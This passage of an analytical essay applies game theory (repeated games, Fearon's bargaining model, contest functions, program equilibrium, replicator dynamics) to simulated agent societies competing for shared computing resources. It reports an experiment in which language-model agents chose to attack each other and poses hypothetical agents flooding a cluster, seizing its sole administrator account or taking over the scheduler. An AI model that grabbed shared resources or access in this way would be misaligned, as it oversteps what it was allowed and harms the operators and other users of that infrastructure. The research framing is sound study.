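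Their main finding is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, which then have more reason to attack. Suppose Blue finds untraceable floods and considers Gold and Silver equally likely culprits. If Blue punishes one of them, with probabilities that match its suspicions, q is 0.5 for Gold, and Gold shows restraint at any discount factor above 0.67. If Silver then becomes more aggressive and Blue comes to think it three times as likely a culprit as Gold, Gold's q falls to 0.25 and its threshold rises to 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.75, Gold starts to flood, although its own payoffs and patience haven't changed. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country that always blames the usual suspects leaves everyone else free to attack.

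Better detection can sometimes weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence improves when a defender reduces false alarms, or when it fails to notice attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. But deterrence can weaken when a defender detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or when it seeks so much certainty that it may stop acting on good evidence. A defender that can commit to a policy in advance should sometimes retaliate less after ambiguous attacks. Their model covers a single opportunity to attack rather than a long relationship, so it doesn't provide a discount factor. A simulation of repeated dealings would still need to record false alarms, missed attacks and misattributed attacks separately, because a single accuracy score wouldn't show whether a change in detection is likely to strengthen or weaken deterrence.

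### Punishing a society for what one member did

Sometimes Blue knows that the flood came from Gold but not which of Gold's agents sent it, so it can only punish Gold as a whole. Suppose one of Gold's three agents sends a flood on its own and keeps the 2 extra jobs, while all three share the later loss of 2 jobs per round. The offender bears only a third of the punishment, so its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With n agents the threshold is n/(n + 1), or 0.91 for a society of ten. Collective punishment therefore deters a society that acts as one player much better than it deters individual agents in a large society.

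Alternatively, Blue can overlook offences by individual Gold agents and rely on Gold to punish them. Gold's agents probably have better records of what their own members do. If they catch an offender 90% of the time and permanently exclude it from the gains from cooperation, its threshold is 0.53. Both arrangements can be equilibria. The first relies on fear of a feud between the societies to keep members in line, and one mistake may start that feud. Under the second, one agent loses its standing after a mistake, but the societies stay at peace as long as Blue believes that Gold punishes its own members.

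Some evidence from villages supports the idea that groups find it easier to sanction their own members. Wolitzky's *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) reviews a study of rural western Kenya by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty. Ethnically diverse areas had worse-funded schools and worse-maintained wells, and their school committees put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees. Miguel and Gugerty suggest that people within a group have the dense networks that sanctions need. Wolitzky points out, however, that their formal model assumes that groups sanction their own members more easily and doesn't derive it.

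The models so far assume that the same parties keep meeting, but in a large population an agent may never again meet the one that cheated it. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that cooperation can still survive, because a defection against one agent leads others to impose sanctions. In one of his results, agents know only their own experience. An agent that meets a defector starts to defect itself, its later partners do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the agent that began it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, call these contagion strategies. In Kandori's other result, every agent carries a label, such as a reputation, that changes with its conduct by a fixed rule, which lets the community sustain any outcome that benefits everyone.

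Contagion is a fragile basis for a simulated society, since one faulty agent that always defects could make cooperation collapse. Wolitzky argues that once a model allows for a small amount of incomplete information, community enforcement requires sanctions against particular offenders, which depend on extensive information and communication. Labels are weaker when an agent can drop a bad name and return under a new one, because its prospects can then never fall below a newcomer's. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that with occasional mistakes this limits how much cooperation a population can reach, however patient its members are. Roughly the best arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate while established members sometimes take advantage of them. A program can usually change its name easily, so researchers should state whether the agents in their simulation can do this.

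### Too many equilibria

Cooperation can last under the conditions above, but they don't guarantee it. Both societies flooding in every round is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, because neither gains by holding back alone.

According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its minmax payoff can result from some equilibrium. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the flooding game this is 1, since Blue can flood forever and Gold's best response is to flood as well. With more than two players, the theorem also requires a technical condition on the payoffs.

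Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Gold always shows restraint while Blue floods in every second round, and any departure from this pattern leads both to flood for good. Blue averages 4 jobs per round and Gold 1.5. Gold accepts this because it would get only 1 per round if both flooded, and the arrangement is stable once δ reaches about 0.85. At that discount factor, equal restraint, exploitation and permanent flooding are all equilibria. Any of them would be consistent with the theory if observed in a simulation, so the theory is hard to refute and the model on its own is a poor guide to what will happen.

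One way to narrow the possible outcomes is to ask how much trust cooperation requires. Suppose Gold believes that Blue will either flood from the start or show restraint until Gold floods. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.5, restraint is worthwhile for Gold only if Gold is certain that Blue will show restraint too. At 0.6, Gold must think restraint at least as likely as flooding, and at 0.9, a 6% chance of restraint is enough. Repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when it is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect. In this game, that requires a discount factor above 0.6.

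Experiments on people partly support this approach. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium. In their earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2007), cooperation declined with experience when it could not be an equilibrium, but it did not always rise when it could, even when cooperation was risk dominant. People learned to cooperate when the payoff from cooperation and the importance of the future were both high enough. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives another critical discount factor for players who can talk before choosing their strategies, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

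The theorem also assumes that players can become more patient while their number stays fixed. Wolitzky notes that in a large population the discount factor may be high without being high relative to the number of players, and that the results are then quite different. A folk theorem for two societies therefore may not hold for the thousands of agents inside them.

### When everyone knows the last round

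If Blue and Gold know that they will play exactly ten rounds, the argument for cooperation fails. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both flood. In round nine each knows that the other will flood in round ten regardless, so restraint earns nothing and both flood again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This collapse of cooperation is called unravelling, and reasoning from the end towards the start is called backward induction. In theory, hiding the exact end isn't enough to prevent unravelling if both societies know an upper limit on the number of rounds, because they can reason backwards from that limit.

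Whether cooperation unravels depends on the game. In the stag hunt, joining the project is an equilibrium even in the last round, so a known end does not undermine cooperation. Unravelling also requires each society to be sure that the other will reason backward from the last round. David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 that a small doubt about this can restore cooperation for most of a long game.

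### Four language models and a choice to attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested several of these ideas on language-model agents. All agents in a game used the same model, which was OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet, or Google's Gemini. In each period, each agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended after any period with an attack. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma but gave no numerical payoffs.

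In the baseline, two agents played for up to ten periods without being told the limit. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that the game would last ten periods, or giving them a public channel for messages. Each model played 20 games under each condition, for a total of 320. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack. The rows for single models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

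| | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| **Gemini** | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| **Sonnet** | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| **All four** | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Chupilkin concludes that the models reproduce familiar mechanisms from international relations theory: conflict becomes more likely with more actors, cooperation unravels when the actors know when the game will end, and communication supports restraint through signalling and reciprocity. The overall pattern is clear despite the small number of games per model. The explanations are less certain, and the timing of the attacks casts doubt on at least one of them.

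Of the 52 baseline games that ended in an attack, 51 ended in the first period, so the attackers had almost never seen the other side act. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on what the victim can do in later rounds, but in this game an attack ended play, so nobody could retaliate. An attacker did give up any future peaceful periods, which might work like a permanent punishment, but the prompt didn't specify whether payoffs added up over time or what the agents would get once the game was over.

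It is also impossible to say whether 65% is more or less conflict than the theory predicts, because the ranking of payoffs alone doesn't determine the critical discount factor. Payoffs of 5, 4.8, 1 and 0 fit the ranking, and so do payoffs of 5, 2.6, 2 and 0, but in an ordinary repeated game with permanent retaliation the first set gives a factor of 0.05 and the second gives 0.8. The agents didn't know the chance of another period either, so each model had to guess both that chance and the critical factor. GPT-5 apparently treated the game almost as a single round, and wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet wrote about testing whether a cooperative pattern could emerge. The prompt left enough open that neither approach was wrong.

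Allowing messages did reduce attacks, but probably not for the reason Chupilkin proposes. By his description, messages became visible to the other agent only in later periods, so no agent could have read one before making its first choice. Yet attacks in the first period fell from 51 games without messages to 33 with them, which accounts for the whole difference between the two conditions. Perhaps the prospect of talking made a longer game look more valuable, or the mention of a public channel made the situation seem more cooperative. The agents later made pledges and even rules, such as a GPT-5 agent's proposal to announce any attack one round ahead, but these came too late to explain the drop.

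Part of the increase with three agents occurs simply because there is one more agent that might attack. If each GPT-5 Mini agent attacks half the time, at least one of two agents attacks in 75% of games, which matches the model's baseline conflict rate. With three agents, the rate would rise to 87.5% without any agent becoming more aggressive. The same calculation for each model gives an average of 71%, so the extra agent alone accounts for about 6 of the 16 percentage points. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline but did in some of the three-agent games. Chupilkin's explanation, that a third party makes agents more afraid of someone else striking first, may well be right for Sonnet. The other three models already attacked so often that this effect would be hard to detect in them.

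The games with a known end provide the best evidence for the theory, because agents often worked through backward induction in their written reasoning. Even so, 20 of the 80 games stayed peaceful beyond the first period, while strict backward induction predicts that none would. Chupilkin doesn't report timing by model, but Sonnet also played 20 games in this condition, so the other three models may have attacked in the first period while Sonnet held out for a while. The rule that an attack ends the game also complicates the prediction. The payoffs of 5, 4.8, 1 and 0 add up over time, so an agent that expects the other to do nothing in period nine gets 5 by attacking then but 5.8 by waiting, even if both attack in period ten.

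The experiment therefore mostly tests a model's first move when the prompt suggests there will be future rounds, and reveals little about how agents sustain cooperation over time. A closer test would give two agents the flooding game with its actual payoffs, let play continue after a flood, and state the chance of another round. At a chance of 0.4, steady restraint can't be an equilibrium. At 0.55 it can, but only for agents that trust each other. At 0.65, restraint is the better choice even if an agent sees only even odds that the other will show it too, though tit for tat still can't enforce it. At 0.9, tit for tat can enforce it as well. If the agents cooperated equally often at all four values, the researcher would know that they were responding to the mention of future rounds and ignoring how much those rounds were worth.

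## Modelling bargaining and fighting over resources

In the flooding game, Blue and Gold can choose between restraint and flooding, but neither can propose a different division of the pool. Societies that can negotiate could split the 100 units in any way, such as 60 to 40, so a model of a fight between them has to explain why they didn't agree on a split. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. Because fighting destroys resources, two sides could instead agree in advance on the result they expect from a fight and share what it would have destroyed. An explanation must show why they missed a deal that both preferred, not just that an attack looked attractive to one side or that no authority could prevent it. Fearon wrote about states, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied the model to humans and AI systems.

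### The bargaining range

Suppose Blue and Gold are dividing a pool of resources worth 1. If they fight, Blue has a 0.6 probability of winning, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs Blue 0.10 and Gold 0.15. Blue can then expect 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 from a fight, and Gold can expect 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Blue prefers any share above 0.50 to fighting. Gold prefers any share above 0.25, which leaves Blue less than 0.75. The bargaining range, where both prefer a division to a fight, therefore consists of Blue shares between 0.50 and 0.75. In general, if p is Blue's chance of winning, the range runs from p minus Blue's cost of fighting to p plus Gold's cost.

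The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, here 0.25, so some deal is better for both whenever fighting is costly. Relative strength affects only where the range lies. If Blue's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.70 to 0.95. If Gold conceded enough, Blue would get better terms and have no more reason to fight than before. The default split of 50 units each would then risk a fight only if the societies couldn't renegotiate it.

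The deal they reach depends on how they bargain. If Gold can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers Blue 0.50, which Blue has no reason to refuse. If Blue makes the only demand, it asks for 0.75.

Fearon's result rests on a few assumptions. Both sides know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither likes to gamble, so each would take half the pool over an even chance of all or nothing. The pool can be divided finely. Finally, each side is a unitary actor, which rules out the Blue ruler in the token game, who kept the winnings and left the costs to its subjects. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) relaxes this last assumption by splitting one side into two factions. The ruling faction may fight if winning would make it much more likely to stay in power, even though its society as a whole would do better with a deal.

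### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Two sides can miss a deal because of private information, which means that one side knows something about its own costs or strength that the other doesn't. Suppose Blue makes the only demand and doesn't know whether a fight would cost Gold 0.15 or 0.05. Gold would accept a Blue share of up to 0.75 if its cost is high, but only up to 0.65 if its cost is low. Blue is therefore sure to get 0.65 if it demands that much. But if Blue thinks there is an 80% chance that Gold's cost is high, and expects 0.50 from a fight, demanding 0.75 gives it an average of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. Blue therefore demands 0.75 and accepts a 20% risk of a fight. The higher demand is better for Blue whenever it puts the chance of a high cost above 60%.

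Gold could try to prevent the fight by telling Blue that its cost is low. But it would say the same if its cost were high, because it would benefit from a lower demand by Blue either way, so Blue learns nothing from the claim. Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't explain a war between rational states, since they could tell each other what they know. He concludes that they must also have a motive to misstate it. To be believed, a state may have to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and this can make war more likely.

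Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but it couldn't use this to get better terms. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have helped Russia counter it.

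Hidden costs are easier to deal with than hidden strength. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, explain that if only the costs are private and striking first brings no advantage, a mediator can prevent a fight by proposing shares equal to each side's chance of winning. Here those shares are 0.6 for Blue and 0.4 for Gold. Each society prefers this to a fight whatever its costs are, so neither needs to reveal them.

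No such proposal works when strength is private. Suppose Gold would win a fight with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. As before, fighting reduces Blue's payoff by 0.10 and Gold's by 0.15. Blue thinks Gold is strong with probability 0.2, so it puts its own chance of winning at 0.6. A strong Gold expects 0.65 from a fight and won't accept less. If a strong Gold could get 0.65 without risking a fight, a weak Gold could get the same by pretending to be strong. Blue would then be left with 0.35 in every case, and it would refuse because it expects 0.50 from a fight. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, the chance of a fight in this example is at least 9%, whatever bargaining procedure the two sides use and even if a court would enforce any agreement.

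Private information is a poor explanation for long fights. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve. He also points out that Britain moved closer to war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, whereas in the standard models better information leads to a settlement. If Blue and Gold are still fighting after a hundred rounds that have shown how strong each of them is, private information is probably not the cause.

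An observer also can't use the presence of private information to predict when a particular fight will start. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a single war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example with hidden costs, Blue reasons the same way and makes the same demand every time, and a fight follows in a fifth of cases. A researcher would need many runs to see whether private information had made fights more common.

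### Deals that nobody can enforce

Two societies that know everything about each other may still fight if one would later gain by breaking a deal. This is called a commitment problem, and it arises when nobody can enforce agreements, as between states, or between societies of agents on a cluster whose scheduler doesn't enforce contracts.

Two sides may also fight because a prize cannot be divided. Suppose Blue and Gold both want the only administrator account on the cluster. Whichever side goes without it gets nothing and would rather fight, for an expected 0.50 if it is Blue or 0.25 if it is Gold. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could in principle cause a war, but doubts that this happens often, because the two sides can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, seem to have avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

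Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible prize isn't a separate cause of fighting. A fight is already a lottery, in which Blue wins the account with a probability of 0.6, but both players lose something by fighting. A draw with the same odds and no fighting is worth 0.60 to Blue and 0.40 to Gold, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 from a fight, so both would agree to it in advance. But the loser of the draw then has nothing and would do better to fight. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. If the cluster enforces the result of the draw, the indivisible prize causes no fight.

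An advantage in striking first creates another commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that Blue wins with a probability of 0.6 + f if it attacks first and 0.6 − f if Gold does. Blue now needs at least 0.50 + f to keep the peace, and Gold will let Blue have at most 0.75 − f. At f = 0.05, the workable range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.70. Above f = 0.125 it disappears, because the shares that Blue and Gold each need to refrain from attacking add up to more than the whole pool. Fearon thinks this extreme case is rare, and that a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range and makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

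Such an advantage also makes suspicion dangerous. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each player has a private cost of attacking, and a few players have such a low cost that they attack whatever the other does. Players with slightly higher costs then strike first out of fear of meeting one of them, which gives players with still higher costs a reason to strike, and so on. Under some assumptions everyone attacks, even though everyone would prefer peace.

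#### When one side is losing strength

A commitment problem can also arise because strength changes over time. Suppose there are two periods, each with a pool worth 1, and Blue gives them equal weight. Blue would win a fight with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and a fight in the first period settles both periods. Gold makes the offers.

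If Blue fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, the most Gold can give it in the first period is the whole pool, worth 1. In the second period, Blue could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a fight, so Gold offers it only 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, so Blue fights now.

Both sides would prefer some deals to fighting. If Blue got 0.8 in each period, it would have 1.6 in total and Gold would have 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 from fighting. But once Gold is strong, it has no reason to give Blue 0.8, and Blue knows this. Fearon points out that a declining side in this position attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack.

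If Blue's chance falls only to 0.7, Gold has to offer it 0.6 in the second period. Blue can then get up to 1.6 by waiting, so peace is possible. Gold would need to offer at least 0.9 in the first period, which would leave Gold with 0.5 in total, more than the 0.3 it expects from a fight.

The result for falls of intermediate size depends on who makes the offer in the second period. The table shows the most Blue can get by waiting, whereas fighting now gives Blue 1.5.

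| Blue's chance in the second period | Gold makes the second offer | Blue makes the second offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

When Blue's chance of winning falls to 0.2, no bargaining procedure can prevent the fight. Gold could get 0.7 in the second period by fighting, which leaves Blue with at most 0.3. If Blue's chance falls only to 0.5, letting Blue make the later offer is enough to prevent the fight. Researchers who simulate a shift in power should therefore report who makes the offers as well as how strong each side is.

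Powell shows that the same mechanism explains fights caused by a first-strike advantage, since a side that chooses to talk lets its opponent strike first. In general, a fight is unavoidable when one side's fighting prospects improve in a single period by more than peace would save. A rising society can therefore gain by limiting its own growth. If Gold could hold Blue's chance at 0.6 instead of letting it fall to 0.2, Blue would be willing to wait and Gold would get 0.5 instead of 0.3.

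#### When the prize is a source of strength

Conceding computing time to an opponent is risky because it may help the opponent win fights. Suppose a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and Gold's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its current share of the pool. With a starting share of 0.10, Gold would win with probability 0.54 and expects 0.44 from a fight. Blue expects 0.36, so it will give up at most 0.64. If concessions didn't affect strength, any Gold share between 0.44 and 0.64 would satisfy both sides. But each concession makes Gold stronger and raises the share it needs to stay peaceful, so Gold wouldn't be satisfied until it held about 0.67, which is more than Blue will give up. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to keep coming back.

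Blue can avoid the trap by handing over a little in each round, if Gold can promise to stay peaceful for one round at a time or needs a round to turn new computing time into strength. Blue then always has something left to offer. Fearon later showed that peace can last in this case, as long as Gold's strength rises smoothly with its share. If strength jumps at some point, for example because a certain amount of computing time lets Gold take over the scheduler, Blue may prefer to fight before Gold reaches that point. Powell found that when a fight destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, only a fairly large jump makes fighting certain.

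### Spending on the ability to fight

So far Blue's chance of winning has been given in advance. A contest function makes it depend on what each side spends on conflict. In the simplest version, known as a Tullock contest, the chances are proportional to spending, so if Blue spends x and Gold spends y, Blue wins with probability x/(x + y). As *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) explains, neither side gets back what it spends, whether it wins or loses. A shared queue can work this way. If the cluster picks the next job at random from all the requests it has received, a society's chance of getting the slot is its share of the requests.

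The prize is the whole pool of 100 units. If Blue spends x units and its rival spends y, Blue's expected payoff is 100x/(x + y) − x. An extra unit of spending raises Blue's expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)², so Blue should keep spending until this gain falls to 1, the amount of the extra spending. If the two sides are equal, they spend the same amount, so x = y and the condition becomes 100/(4x) = 1. Each side spends 25 units, for a total of 50, and has an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25.

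If both spent only 5, their chances would be the same and each would expect 45. But if Gold spent 5, Blue could raise its own spending to about 17 and expect about 60. Waste grows with more competitors. Ten equal agents each spend 9, using up 90 of the 100 units.

Two societies can lose half of a pool of 100 units even when they agree on how to divide it. Each may spend 25 units building up its strength, after which they compare strengths and split the pool evenly without a fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note in *Economics of Conflict* that groups can arm in order to bargain or deter, without open conflict. A researcher who counts only fights would call the two societies peaceful and miss the 50 units they spent on arming.

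Spending on arms to keep the peace can also give both sides a reason to fight. If Blue and Gold each spend 25 on arms every round and split a pool of 100, each has 25 left per round. A decisive fight at even odds would give each an expected 50 per round from then on, because the winner would keep all 100 and have nobody to arm against. If enough rounds remain, both would rather fight once than keep arming. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

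Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* contrasts formulas based on the ratio of the two sides' spending with formulas based on the difference. Under the proportional rule, which uses the ratio, a society that spends nothing loses to any opponent that spends something. In the difference form, a society that spends x against an opponent's y wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y))), an S-shaped curve where k measures how much each extra unit of spending matters. At k = 0.02, a society that spends nothing against 25 still wins 38% of the time. An extra unit of spending then never raises expected winnings by more than half a unit, so neither side spends anything. Equal societies with the same prize can therefore waste half of it or none of it, depending on the formula, and researchers need to choose the one that matches how their simulated conflict works.

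The formula can also let one side fight more effectively than the other. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) sets out a general version in which each contestant has its own way of turning effort into a chance of winning. If each unit Blue spends counts double, each society spends about 22, Blue wins two thirds of the time, and together they waste slightly less than equal opponents would.

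### Commitments made by programs

States find it hard to bind their future governments, but a program's code may determine what it will do. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other before acting. In the flooding game, Blue could submit a program that keeps to 50 units if Gold's program has identical text, and floods otherwise. If Gold submits the same program, both finish three jobs, but if Gold submits anything else, Blue floods and Gold finishes at most one. Neither gains by switching to another program, so restraint is an equilibrium even in a single round.

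The same ability could prevent the fight over shifting power. If Gold could show Blue a program that will give Blue 0.8 of the pool in the second period, Blue would have no reason to attack in the first. But Blue would have to know that the program it sees is the one that will run, and that Gold can't replace it once Gold is strong.

Comparing texts is too strict for most purposes, since two programs can behave identically and still differ in a variable name. A more flexible program would try to prove something about how the other will behave. The online post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an agent that demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Reading the code is also of limited use if the agent runs on a language model, because its behaviour can't be read directly from the model's weights. The post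 mentions that AI systems might develop tools for interpreting models to make their commitments verifiable.

Credible promises don't help with every cause of conflict. In the example with hidden strength, the 9% minimum applies even if every agreement is binding, so better commitments can't reduce it. The societies would need a way to verify how strong Gold is, and Gold may have good reasons to refuse inspection. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an unarmed country turns inspectors away because an aggressive opponent might attack if it knew the country was unarmed. Armed countries refuse inspections too, so refusing doesn't reveal that a country is unarmed.

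The ability to commit can also cause fights. Suppose Blue commits to accepting no less than 0.70 of the pool, and Gold, before it learns of this, commits to accepting no less than 0.45. Either demand alone would allow a deal in the bargaining range, but together they add up to 1.15 times the pool, so the societies fight. Thomas Schelling compared this to two people who bargain by post and each sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives.

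In a model that Baliga and Sjöström review, both sides try to bind themselves to a high demand whenever trying reduces their payoff only slightly. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and war follows if both succeed, so the chance of war is q². Raising q from 50% to 90% therefore raises the chance of war from 25% to 81%. More reliable commitment technology could make war more likely if nothing stops both sides from using it at once.

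A conditional commitment can reduce this danger. Blue could bind itself to accept no less than 0.70 unless Gold has made an incompatible commitment, in which case both settle halfway between their demands. But if Gold knows this in advance, it can gain by making a more extreme demand. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* therefore focuses on what happens before the programs are final. Agents may bind themselves in part, wait to learn more, or block news of the other's commitments so that an early demand can't influence them. Blocking this news is risky because the other agent may do the same. The post assumes that there are only two agents, that all commitments are fully credible and that nobody has private information, but it doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium.

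Program equilibrium shows that a deal can hold, but it doesn't determine which deal the societies will choose. Even when programs can read each other perfectly, many equilibria are possible, as in the folk theorem. For example, programs that depend on each other could sustain the same unequal arrangement, in which Blue floods half the time and Gold always holds back.

### Choosing between bargaining and repetition

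A repeated game is the better model when each round resembles the last and an injured society can still respond, and a bargaining model is better when a fight can settle the matter for good. If the scheduler restores 50 units to each society every round, no flood can eliminate Gold, and the threat of retaliation can protect it. But if a flood lets Blue lock Gold out of the cluster, Gold can't retaliate, so tit for tat is useless however long the game might have lasted. Chupilkin's experiment with language models was closer to this second case because any attack ended the game, although the agents couldn't propose a division.

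Greater patience can have opposite effects in the two models. In the flooding game, a higher discount factor makes restraint easier to sustain. In the two-period example where Blue's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, it makes a fight more likely, because victory brings benefits in both periods but Blue bears the losses from fighting only once. If Blue gives the second period a weight below about 0.43, it accepts the whole pool in the first period and lets its strength decline. At 0.9, a weight at which tit for tat can sustain peace in the flooding game, Blue attacks. A researcher who hopes to reduce conflict by making simulated agents more patient should therefore first check whether a single fight can remove one side and whether the balance of strength is about to change.

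## Modelling two species or populations that adapt to each other

Bargaining models assume that each side can work out how much it would lose in a fight. Soybeans, bacteria and simple programs can't do this, but populations of them still adapt to each other. Evolutionary game theory models this by tracking how common each strategy becomes. In Choi and Bowles's model of war, selection also acted between groups of one species. In the models in this section, selection acts separately within each of two populations, and how well a strategy does in one depends on which strategies are common in the other.

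### From one population to two

The standard model is the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of a population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy spreads faster the further its payoff exceeds the average. A strategy that nobody uses stays unused, because the equation leaves out mutation.

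Take the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 40 units of computing time and an injury cost of 100. Two Hawks each expect (40 − 100)/2 = −30 units. A Hawk gets 40 from a Dove, which gets nothing, and two Doves get 20 each. If a share x of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk averages 40 − 70x and a Dove averages 20 − 20x, so the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(20 − 50x).

Hawks spread while x is below 0.4 and decline while x is above it. The population therefore settles at 40% Hawks, which is the prize divided by the loss from injury. Each agent then averages 12 units per meeting, compared with 20 in a population of only Doves.

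Suppose instead that Blue's agents meet only Gold's, and that agents copy successful members of their own society but never of the other. With x as the share of Hawks in Blue and y as the share in Gold, there are two equations:

dx/dt = a · x(1 − x)(20 − 50y)

dy/dt = b · y(1 − y)(20 − 50x)

The constants a and b set how fast each society adapts. The success of Blue's Hawks now depends on how many Hawks Gold has.

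A mix of 40% Hawks in both societies is still a resting point, but it is unstable. In a single population, a rise to 45% makes Hawks earn 2.5 units less than Doves, so their share falls back. With two populations, a rise to 45% in Gold makes Blue's Hawks earn 2.5 units less than Blue's Doves. Blue's share of Hawks then falls, so Gold's Hawks earn more than Gold's Doves, and Gold moves further from 40%. Eventually every Gold agent plays Hawk and every Blue agent plays Dove. If both societies adapt equally fast, the one that starts with more Hawks becomes all Hawk and wins every contest. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, describe how the mixed state of the snowdrift game, which ranks its payoffs in the same order as Hawk-Dove, is stable within one species but unstable between two.

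The division into Hawks and Doves ends the fighting. Hawks get 40 units per meeting and Doves get nothing, so the average is 20, compared with 12 in a single population.

### The Red King effect

The Red Queen hypothesis holds that species locked in a contest, such as parasites and their hosts, benefit from evolving faster. In *The Red King effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied how two species divide the benefits of a mutualism, a relationship that helps both. They found that the slower-evolving species can more often end up with the larger share.

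The Hawk-Dove example shows how this happens, although it involves more conflict than a mutualism. Suppose Gold adapts eight times as fast as Blue and every starting combination of x and y is equally likely. The outcome depends on which societies start with more than 40% Hawks.

| Hawks at the start | Share of starting points | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue above 40%, Gold below** | 24% | Blue becomes all Hawk |
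| **Gold above 40%, Blue below** | 24% | Gold becomes all Hawk |
| **Both above 40%** | 36% | Hawks decline in both; Gold usually drops below 40% first and gives way |
| **Both below 40%** | 16% | Hawks spread in both; Gold usually passes 40% first and takes over |

If both societies start at 60% Hawks, Blue has only fallen to 59% by the time Gold reaches 40%. From then on Blue's Hawks earn more than its Doves, so their share rises until Blue is all Hawk. If both start at 20%, Blue's slower change is a disadvantage. Gold reaches 40% when Blue has only risen to 21%, and Gold becomes all Hawk instead.

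Adapting slowly therefore helps a society when both start out aggressive and hurts it when both start out mild. With these payoffs, more starting points are aggressive than mild, so Blue wins from about 56% of all starting points. Blue's share can't exceed 60%, no matter how much faster Gold adapts.

In a book chapter on the same effect, Bergstrom and Lachmann describe slow evolution as a form of commitment, because it "effectively ties the hands of a species". O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares it with Thomas Schelling's account of two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. The comparison fits populations that start out aggressive, but a population that starts out mild and adapts slowly has committed itself to giving way.

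The size of the effect also depends on the simplifying assumption that all starting points are equally likely. If aggression begins as a rare mutation in both populations, both start far below the threshold and the faster one usually wins. A claim that slow species do better therefore needs evidence about where the populations started.

### What reverses it

The payoffs determine how many starting points favour the slower society. In Hawk-Dove, adapting slowly is an advantage overall if the prize is less than half the injury cost. Raising the prize from 40 to 70 moves the threshold to 70% Hawks. Most starting points where speed matters are then mild, and the slower society can win from as few as 30% of all starting points.

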